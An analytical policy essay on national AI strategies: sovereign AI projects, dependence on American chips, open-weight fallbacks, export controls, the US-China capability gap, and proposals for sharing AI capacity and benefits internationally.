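CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if it has a formal basis, such as a contract, a law or an official strategy that names it, and a material contribution from the government, which can be land, tax credits or computing time as well as money. If the budget is public, the government must have contributed at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If the budget isn't public, CNAS's researchers judge the project by signs of scale, such as hardware or model size. The index excludes the United States, China and contracts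 that only buy ready-made AI services.

Under these rules, a modest dataset counts for as much as a national supercomputer, so the number of projects is a poor measure of capacity. Because ready-made services don't count, a government that manages its dependence by buying well may not appear at all. CNAS also warns that it may miss projects without documents in English or another easily translated language.

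The ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of the money that governments have disclosed, according to CNAS. These totals mix announced plans with money already spent, so a country that has announced a large plan can rank above one that has already paid for a working cluster. The top ten's share could fall if some of the biggest plans are never carried out.

More than three-fifths of projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have a disclosed American partner. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, down from the 52 per cent that Joshi quotes from a few months earlier. About half of the projects added in 2026 name no foreign partner, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that governments have found other chips.

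Suppliers have noticed that their customers want control. Meinhardt and colleagues count 25 countries where Nvidia has led or supported ready-made computing centres, which it calls AI factories. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue.

Some of these products do give the buyer more control. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that it can't read their data. But Microsoft and Amazon promise to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take this promise as an admission that American law still applies to those services. A lawsuit would be little help in the first weeks of a cut-off, as the June 2026 directive showed.

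### Four national programmes

The United Arab Emirates has used its wealth to get close to the American frontier in AI. Joshi reports that it has spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. According to Syed and colleagues, it plans a campus of up to five gigawatts with 2.5 million Nvidia chips. It also has its own open-weight models, such as Falcon and Jais. It accepted American conditions to get the American chips. Joshi sees its investments in American firms as a kind of insurance, presumably because the United States would also lose something by cutting it off. Few other countries could afford such investments.

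South Korea's A.X K1, the model that SK Telecom's consortium trained from scratch, was far cheaper. Training took 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 chips, or 1.8 million to 2.7 million chip-hours. Assuming a chip rents for $2 to $4 an hour, the run cost roughly $4 million to $11 million, not counting staff and failed experiments. The government gave grants and SK Telecom bought the chips. The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so no foreign supplier can take it away. But the chips were Nvidia's, so a larger successor would probably depend on the United States being willing to sell more. The consortium includes a Korean chip company, Rebellions, which might eventually reduce that dependence.

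Switzerland also trained its own model, Apertus, which is less capable than frontier models. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. Public bodies can run Apertus themselves, without sending their documents to a foreign company. The developers still relied on foreign hardware, since they trained it on Alps, a public Swiss supercomputer with Nvidia chips.

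India has concentrated on using AI, while still relying on American technology. Its government supports Sarvam, a family of models meant to cover all 22 national languages. Rural patients can use Sarvam to get medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp, which Meta owns. American firms supplied all 38,000 chips in the national AI mission's computing facility as of early 2026, according to Joshi.

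India has also agreed to host a supercomputer from the Emirati technology group G42, with Emirati money, American chips and Indian rules on data. Joshi treats this as a model of managed interdependence. The arrangement gives India computing power it might not otherwise have, but G42 reportedly intends to own and operate such facilities for the governments that host them. India would then need the goodwill of both the Emirates and the United States.

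All four countries rely on American chips, but a cut-off would hurt them differently. South Korea and Switzerland would still have working models, though they would struggle to train better ones. India would keep Sarvam but might lose the app patients use to reach it. The Emirates would have an enormous stock of ageing chips.

### What a small state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with little AI capacity cannot train frontier models, and that trying would divert money from more useful security measures. They suggest cheaper investments, whose costs they have roughly estimated themselves.

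| What the state pays for | Indicative cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdrawing its model |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
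| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Neglect by the global market |
| People who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Buying systems that nobody can judge |

The estimate for domestic machines looks reasonable. Syed and colleagues model a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips whose servers draw 1.31 megawatts. At Epoch AI's rate of $44 million per megawatt, the cluster would cost about $58 million to build. The actual cost would probably be somewhat higher, because buyers for a small site pay higher prices than buyers for a giant one.

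The cluster's environmental impact depends heavily on its location. Syed and colleagues calculate that it would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's grid, 1,964 tonnes in Kenya and 412 tonnes in Sweden. In the Emirates, cooling by evaporation would use 34.3 million litres of water a year, while immersing the chips in liquid would cut that to about 0.6 million. A country with a dirty or unreliable grid could put its cluster in a friendly neighbouring country, but it would then depend on that neighbour.

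Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to practise switching to a stored open-weight model. The second country matters because one government can restrict two of its own companies at once. Service could also be interrupted if a supplier fails or changes hands. They describe the leading developers as financially fragile because investment in them far exceeds their earnings.

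Britain shows how much a wealthy country can achieve with this approach. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public compute twentyfold by 2030, and its AI Security Institute can test models itself. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer can support a good deal of public work, but it draws only about 5 megawatts, while a one-gigawatt data centre campus draws about 200 times as much.

Britain can't buy guaranteed access to American frontier models on its own. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate for it, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. This is the weakest part of the case for managing dependence, because another government could still withhold the best models.

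### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model is the obvious fallback for a country that rents its main AI from abroad, because nobody can change or withdraw a copy that the government has stored. Britain's AI Security Institute says users can also host such models privately, without sending data back to the developer.

Many countries already build on foreign open-weight models. Of the 25 national model projects that name the model they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama, according to CNAS. Chinese models were largely absent from these projects before 2025, but Alibaba's Qwen now appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

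Open-weight models are free to download, but running a large one requires expensive hardware. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer, Moonshot AI, recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run it. The $58 million cluster could hold sixteen copies at 64 chips each. Smaller models are much easier to run. *Open-weight models* reports Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

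Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general index of capability. The gap was 8 points. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so it would take nearly seven months to gain 8 points, and the four-month figure may understate the lag.

Open-weight models lag further behind on specialised tests. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI found them six to seven months behind in cyber security and about seven months behind in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI measured a cyber gap of up to ten months through most of 2025. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI put the gap at four to seven months by August 2026.

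A gap of a few months can make a large practical difference. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never got arbitrary code to run on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about twenty of the flaws.

A ministry that uses AI to draft letters would hardly notice such a difference, but a cyber-defence agency might. Even at the agency, much of the daily work, such as sorting logs and deciding which software to patch first, doesn't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing model "a floor, not parity", which seems right.

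The supplying state can withhold its next model, even though it can't recall copies already downloaded. China might restrict later releases if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The United States could also interfere with access to Chinese models. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a trade group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the government to defend access to them. American limits could close the cloud services many users need to reach these models, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the parameters and own enough machines to run them.

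A stored model also becomes outdated. If it is four months behind when releases stop, it will be sixteen months behind a year later. The fallback gives a government time to find another supplier or train its own model, and it is most useful to a country that has already planned which it would do.

### The builders' reply

Supporters of building AI at home can point out that governments are moving toward it. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between the index's release in April 2026 and its mid-year update. Governments now back 21 projects to train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS says these make up about 40 per cent of all model projects, although 21 of the roughly 63 it tracks would be a third.

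The 37 per cent probably overstates their independence. CNAS's entry for A.X K1 lists eleven partners, all South Korean, even though the project uses Nvidia chips. So a project can have no disclosed foreign partner and still depend on a foreign company for its most important input. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

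Builders also argue that a weaker model under one's own control can be good enough, and Ticino's translations are a fair example. But the canton could have kept its documents private with any open-weight model, Swiss or not. Training Apertus gave Switzerland engineers who know how to train another model, and some protection if Meta and Alibaba stop publishing theirs.

The best argument against managed interdependence is that it depends on bargaining power. It works well for a country that has something its suppliers need, such as the Emirates' money, Taiwan's chip factories or the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. Song and colleagues accept this, and advise countries to make themselves indispensable somewhere in the AI stack. But many countries have no such advantage and little prospect of one. They can't do much to deter suppliers from cutting them off, so they have to prepare for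 it.

Preparing need not be expensive. Even if staff and failed experiments made a model like A.X K1 cost several times as much as its final training run, the total would be about the price of the small cluster needed to run it. At that scale the two camps have little to disagree about, and a middle-sized country could reasonably do both. They disagree about gigawatt data centres, which cost tens of billions of dollars and, in almost every country, would still be full of American chips.

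## The case for a wide lead held by a few states

Defenders of a wide lead think the world can be safer if only a few countries supply advanced AI, a concentration that worries supporters of both building at home and managed interdependence. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that a close race pushes democracies to neglect safety and that a clear lead relieves this pressure. It calls for democracies to stay ahead but not to hold a monopoly.

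### How a lead buys time

If a country's best developer is eight months ahead of any foreign rival, it can hold back a finished model for three months of extra testing and still release it five months ahead. It can do the same with every later model without losing more of its lead, as long as its engineers keep working on the next model during the testing. But if a fault forces it to stop development altogether, each stop permanently uses up part of the lead, and three stops of three months would leave it behind.

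Delaying a model's release may also slow followers, because outsiders can't distil a model (train another model on its outputs) until it is released. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model just over four months after OpenAI's similar o1. Many people think DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps through distillation.

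Fewer frontier developers should also be easier to supervise. Inspectors would have few companies to visit, and two or three governments can agree on a safety rule more easily than thirty. Egan adds that chips are easier to control than algorithms or data, because they are physical goods with a narrow supply chain. But a few very rich developers may be hard to supervise well. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

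The companies that share a country's lead also compete with one another, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do in the United States. If two of them are a few weeks apart, neither can wait three months just because Chinese developers are further behind, so the American government would have to make them all wait. Researchers who model AI races formally also disagree about whether a wider gap makes the leader more careful.

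### Whose lead it should be

This argument applies whether or not the leader is a democracy. A two-year Chinese lead would give Chinese developers plenty of time to test their systems. Someone who cared only about reducing competitive pressure should therefore prefer a large Chinese lead to a close race, a conclusion few American defenders of a wide lead would accept.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to lead for separate reasons. They think authoritarian governments are more prone to disaster because officials hide bad news, as they did at Chernobyl. They also fear that AI will let autocrats stop depending on skilled workers and loyal soldiers.

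The fear about autocrats would hold even if Chinese AI never malfunctioned, so only the point about hidden failures is really an argument about accidents. But openness about failures depends on more than elections. Chatham House observes that private companies control most of the testing of their own models and have commercial reasons to withhold what they know. A free press does little for safety if the failures happen inside a company that doesn't have to report them.

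### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose network of democracies, without a formal international body. Members would speed up each other's investments in data centres, do joint safety research and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. They might also get easier access to advanced chips.

The United States needs allies partly because it is short of electricity. It generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours in 2023, while China generated about 9,500, but the United States, its main allies and India together produce well over the Chinese total. The allies' main weakness is that they build slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 42 months in Germany. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million.

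Egan would limit the lead to the United States and its closest allies, Australia and Britain. They would have the largest training clusters, while American companies supplied other partners with less powerful "subfrontier" compute. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, puts American dominance first and treats allies largely as customers for American AI and as partners in export controls.

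### How chip controls should widen the lead

Export controls are the main tool for holding China back. In 2019 the United States persuaded the Netherlands to restrict ASML from selling China the machines that make the most advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and more chipmaking equipment, and in December 2024 it added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China should therefore find it hard to buy the best chips or make replacements.

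Egan explains why a shortage of chips could leave China further and further behind. A developer needs compute to train models, run the experiments that improve the next ones and serve customers. The leader also has its newest model before anyone else does, and can use it to help design the next one. In 2025 Anthropic already spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

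A rough calculation shows how long controls might set a country back. Egan reports that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every five and a half months. Better algorithms have the same effect as another doubling every eight months, so developers' effective compute doubles about every 3.3 months (1 ÷ (1/5.5 + 1/8)). A country with half the leader's compute would be about 3.3 months behind if it had the same algorithms and its compute grew as fast.

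Epoch AI estimated in October that the United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, which implies that China lags by just over nine months. Halving China's relative compute again would add only about three months to that lag. The true effect could be larger if better models speed up research, or smaller if Chinese developers can distil American models.

The controls have also had serious gaps. After October 2022, Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the limits, and it earned more than $9 billion there in the year before the Commerce Department changed the rule. Huawei got 2.9 million advanced chips from TSMC through a shell company. Egan describes a smuggled shipment worth almost twice the department's annual budget for enforcing export controls.

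Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that data centres and exporters must now check who owns or controls their customers. Exporters also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

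Yet the same department has let Nvidia sell China some of its powerful H200 chips, which a government that wanted the widest possible lead wouldn't do. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

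### The gap in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) fitted a statistical model to results from nine benchmarks in five fields to estimate each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 for ability and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high as DeepSeek's.

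The gap depended heavily on the test. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent, close to GPT-5.5's 96 to 100. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it seemed to be only about two months behind.

CAISI belongs to the department that runs export controls, so it has some incentive to find that those controls work. But it chose its tests in advance, and Epoch AI gets a similar result from its own index. On that index, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

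Percentages make the gap look much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May. In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because good models get similar scores near the top of easy tests. Public tests can also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

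Chinese developers have released strong models since CAISI's evaluation. Zhipu said in August that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cyber security benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). But by late November, the new chip rule and American companies' efforts to block distillation seemed to be slowing Chinese developers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports a delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, and EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports another at Tencent.

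Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. As of early December 2026, seven to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the lag, but the best measurement supporting it dates from April.

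### Spending the lead on speed

A leader with time to spare may use it to get further ahead. Chatham House thinks the AI Action Plan aims to shield American industry from hard regulation. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, notes that the plan also directs CAISI to work with leading American developers, but companies take part voluntarily. Even Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who say they want to shift relative progress without accelerating AI overall, mostly recommend ways to build data centres sooner.

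Defenders can reply that only a leader is free to slow down, since a country level with its rival can't wait three months without falling behind, whatever its laws require. They are right that a lead makes caution possible, but caution is likely only if the government commits itself in advance. It could, for example, require a fixed period of testing before release and shorten it only if a rival caught up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour common rules on third-party testing, though they leave the details for later.

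### China's own supply chain

Export controls give China another reason to make its own chips. Egan reports that China's national chip fund has close to $100 billion, and that Chinese authors contribute to 34 per cent of research papers on chip design and manufacture, while American authors contribute to 15 per cent. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its main way of holding China back.

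But China was seeking self-sufficiency long before 2022. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count more than $150 billion of Chinese spending on the chip industry since 2014, with modest results so far. They estimate that China's output of AI chips was 1 to 4 per cent of American output in 2025 and will be 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. Some analysts cited by Egan put Chinese hardware at least four years behind.

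The controls clearly hurt Chinese developers for now. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". How much the objection matters depends on when the most dangerous AI arrives. China will probably still be short of chips if it arrives within a few years, but if it takes fifteen years, the United States may have used up its leverage on much less dangerous systems.

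### Coercion by the leader

Countries without frontier AI would depend on whoever has the lead. Egan counts this as an advantage for the United States, comparable to its influence over the SWIFT banking network. The June 2026 directive showed that the United States can cut off even its allies. In August, Semafor relayed a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between American and Chinese AI. Being a favoured partner may not help for long. Egan named Brazil as one of six priority partners in July 2025, and sixteen months later the Commerce Department singled out Brazil and four other countries for new chip licences.

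A coalition could limit this power, because the United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compare hosting compute to exporting oil as a member of OPEC. Even a country with less than 10% of the world's compute would have influence if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off.

One proposal is to negotiate chip access with allies. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework instead sorted countries into three tiers without much consultation, and Poland's deputy prime minister called his country's exclusion from the top tier "incomprehensible". Negotiation would help allies that have something to offer, but it would do little for countries outside the coalition. It might also make the lead less useful for safety, because a coalition whose members all have leverage would find it harder to agree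 to slow down.

### Stalled negotiations

Chatham House argues that the contest between the United States and China has already stalled talks on global AI governance. The United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' parameters and training. Smaller powers worry about losing access to AI, so they are less keen on strict rules.

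Egan expects the leader to shape global standards, and thinks those standards should eventually include China. A secure leader might well bargain more generously than a nervous one. But a lead of seven to nine months is too small to end the contest, and the United States might have to compete harder for years before it felt secure. Ending the contest also wouldn't be enough to produce an agreement, because Chatham House blames the deadlock on weak institutions and companies' resistance as well.

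## The case for spreading AI capacity and its benefits

Supporters of sharing AI capacity think unequal investment is dangerous as well as unjust, partly because smaller countries are reluctant to accept strict AI rules. They think a government that expects to lose out on AI will act in ways that make everyone less safe, including the leading country.

### How left-out states might react

Suppose a government believes that the first country to build AI that can do most human work will gain a lasting economic and military advantage. If it has a chance of being first, it has reason to hurry. Otherwise, it might build up its conventional or nuclear forces so that it can threaten or even attack the leader before the advantage becomes permanent. The leader then has reason to hide its progress, so its rivals don't know how much time they have. It also becomes less willing to share safety information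 when others need it most.

Countries left out of AI's benefits might also refuse common rules. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, expect some countries to evade safety agreements or stay out of them because they fear holding back their own AI industries. They cite a United Nations count of the countries taking part in seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none. But most of those initiatives came from clubs of richer states, so the count is better evidence that countries were excluded than that they refused to join.

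A government with few options may also deploy whatever AI it can get. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports a UN scientific panel's finding that people can bypass models' safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A ministry that adopts the system may not learn of this weakness from the developer's English tests.

These dangers don't apply equally to all countries. Most of the 160 or so without AI data centres couldn't race to build a frontier model, even if they felt left out. The realistic worries are that they would deploy AI hastily or refuse to accept common rules. The arguments about racing and military threats concern a few rich or heavily armed states, above all China.

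Dennis and colleagues explain how sharing could weaken the motive to race. Suppose a trailing state has a 20 per cent chance of winning a race that would cost it 15 units to enter. Winning is worth 100 units, and losing or staying out is worth 10. Entering raises the state's expected payoff by 18 units (20 per cent of the 90-unit difference), which is more than the cost. If the leader credibly promises enough income and services to make losing or staying out worth 30, entering adds only 14 units, which is less than the cost, so the state does better to stay out.

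If the leader shares technology that also raises the trailing state's chance of winning to 30 per cent, racing adds 21 units and the state enters after all. The numbers are invented, but Dennis and colleagues warn of the same effect, so whether the trailing state races depends heavily on what the leader shares.

They sort equalisation measures into sharing the resources for developing AI, sharing access to finished models and sharing the money that AI earns, and suggest that sharing governance could be a fourth kind. These measures are international steps that narrow differences between countries in AI capability or in what they gain from AI. Among the resources, compute and safety knowledge deserve separate treatment, because extra chips make a country more capable, while safety test results mainly help it to be careful.

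### Money and a share of profits

Governments, charities or AI companies could give money, and a treasury, a company or the board of a fund would decide who gets it. Money is the most flexible thing to share because the recipient could spend it on AI, or on clinics if it needs those more.

The most detailed proposal is the Global Fund for AI in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It would start with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. A steering committee that includes donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide its decisions, and independent panels would assess projects.

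The fund would help countries with unreliable electricity, little expertise and usually no AI strategy. The goal is to give them a strategy, some trained people, useful data and enough compute to adapt existing models within two to four years. If the money were split evenly among the 92 countries that the UN counts as vulnerable, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. A cluster of 1,024 chips would cost about $58 million, so many recipients would have to rent some of their compute.

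One suggested source of money is a voluntary contribution from technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. The cloud market may reach $1.25 trillion by 2028, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023). Even if every cloud company took part, the contribution would raise only $125 million to $625 million a year from a market that size. The UN's precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but that charge is compulsory for passengers, unlike the proposed contribution from companies.

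Bonds might work better. Donors to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds against those pledges. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The UN also suggests that creditors could cancel a country's debt if it spends an equivalent amount on AI capacity.

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" and called for a $3 billion fund, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is less than half of one per cent of the $670 billion that America's biggest technology companies were expected to spend on compute clusters in 2026. The fund is still a proposal. In a later speech carried by GDN Online, Guterres described it as something he had called for. The entry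 in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* tracker is marked "completed", but the completed task was submitting the report.

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) have got a little further with their AI 10 Billion Initiative, which they launched in Nairobi in February 2026. In October, a UNDP delegation spent three days at the bank's headquarters to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that it will start with five countries.

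Other figures from the United Nations and from Dennis and colleagues show how sums and stages vary.

| Initiative | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fund agreed at the Global AI Summit on Africa | $60 billion | Summit resolved in early 2025 to create it |
| American-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | $100 million | Pledge, 2024 |
| AI programmes in Africa backed by Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners | $100 million | Commitment, 2023 |
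| US Export-Import Bank financing for buyers of American AI | Nearly $8 million | Authorised between January 2020 and September 2023 |

The $60 billion fund is the largest sum announced and the furthest from being delivered. The UN warns that several such announcements named no clear source of money. It adds that even if the fund reached every African country, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent announcements.

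AI companies could also share their profits. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, a company would promise to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. It would make the promise early, while doing so still seemed cheap. OpenAI began with a similar cap on investors' returns, but Dennis and colleagues noted that it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors. They found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold.

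### Access to models

A developer can share a model by cutting its price or releasing its weights, or a government can subsidize access. Unless the developer has released the weights, it decides who gets access and can later change that decision. Recipients can use the model in schools and clinics or build their own applications on it, without paying to develop a model themselves.

Price was a barrier when Dennis and colleagues wrote. A ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest countries. Moderate use of a leading Claude model through a developer's interface cost about $18 a month, which was 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

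Cheaper models don't help people who can't get online. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. A free model could widen inequality within a country, because people with good internet connections and technical skills would benefit first.

### Compute

States can pool money for shared machines, and donors or cloud companies can subsidise computing time. Whoever owns the machines decides who may use them. A recipient can use the computing time to run or adapt existing models, or to train small ones of its own.

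The Tony Blair Institute examined 55 countries in 2023 and found that 47 per cent had no local access to AI-optimised cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It proposed that governments, companies and philanthropists finance a compute development fund to subsidise access to AI servers and add to what countries invest in their own data centres. It did not say how large the fund should be.

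The fund might also keep a reserve of AI chips as collateral, so that lenders would finance more infrastructure. But AI chips lose value so quickly that the reserve might be worth little before a long loan was repaid.

The institute's model for pooling is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which already works. The EU and participating states share the cost of supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, and researchers in other member countries can apply for time on them, so a small member can use a machine it could never have bought. The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain also suggest regional pooling, according to Digital Watch's *WEF paper warns of widening AI investment gap*.

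EuroHPC would be hard to copy in poorer regions because its rich members pay for the machines. East Africa had no supercomputers in 2023, by the institute's count, so its governments would have had little to pool without outside money. They would also need reliable electricity, since a power cut can shut down a whole data centre, and they would need engineers to stay. In India, for example, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained there remained in 2022.

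### Safety knowledge

Developers and governments with AI testing institutes could share their testing methods and results. They would pay for staff time and decide what was safe to disclose. A health ministry could use what they shared to check a diagnostic system before its hospitals relied on it. The UN's scientific panel points out that test questions written with native speakers let countries see how a system performs in their own languages.

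Rivals have shared safety information in other fields. The United States tracks objects in space and shares the data with other governments, including China's, because a collision between satellites could endanger every country's satellites. Britain's AI institute was already setting up ways to exchange evaluation results with foreign partners in 2024.

Training officials is another option. The UN reports that over 87 per cent of graduates of a German course on AI governance "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". Governments that already planned a strategy were probably the most likely to send someone, so the course doesn't explain the whole result.

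Safety knowledge is probably the easiest of these things for a leading state to give away, since most of it doesn't help a rival build a stronger model. But some methods that make a model follow instructions safely also make it more useful, and detailed results about how someone broke a model's safeguards could help an attacker.

### A seat in a governing body or joint laboratory

Member states usually pay for an international body and decide how it votes. A seat on one lets a country argue for rules that suit it, but gives it no chips or models unless the other members agree to share them.

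China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members include Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement promises cooperation to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The Xinhua article mentions no budget, compute or models.

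WAICO's membership fits the argument that exclusion drives countries towards other partners. In January 2025, ChatGPT was unavailable in seven UN member states, and four of them (Belarus, China, Russia and Venezuela) are now founding members of WAICO. Brazil and Indonesia also joined, four months before the United States imposed new chip licensing requirements on them. But many of these governments already had close ties with China, so their membership doesn't prove that they joined because of AI policy.

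The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a broader forum, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres named capacity as one of four priorities, alongside safety, human rights and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Participants called for bridging the digital divide, but Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports no new funding.

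The Dialogue can't require anyone to share anything. Governments and companies also still disagree about AI's risks, the safeguards it needs and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the United States and China are moving further apart too.

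A joint laboratory would go further than any of these bodies. The usual model is CERN, where states share the cost of particle physics equipment, though Dennis and colleagues mention it only as a model for pooling compute. Rivals that trained frontier models together would have less reason to race each other, but their researchers would also learn how to build such models at home. No group of rival states has founded such a laboratory.

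### Development aid or a slower race

Most of these measures aim at fairness or development. The proposed UN fund, the AI 10 Billion Initiative and the Tony Blair Institute's compute fund would help poorer countries use AI and build some capacity of their own. EuroHPC supports European industry and technological sovereignty. Export financing helps poorer countries buy AI, but it also wins customers for American companies. WAICO's stated aims include safety as well as fairness, though it doesn't appear to offer any incentive to slow AI development.

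Dennis and colleagues discuss two arrangements that aim to make competition safer, neither of which exists. Leading states could promise other countries part of any AI windfall, along with useful technology, so that those countries have less reason to take risks to catch up. Or they could set up a programme like Atoms for Peace, through which the United States offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Members would get AI benefits in return for developing AI safely and keeping dangerous models away from non-members.

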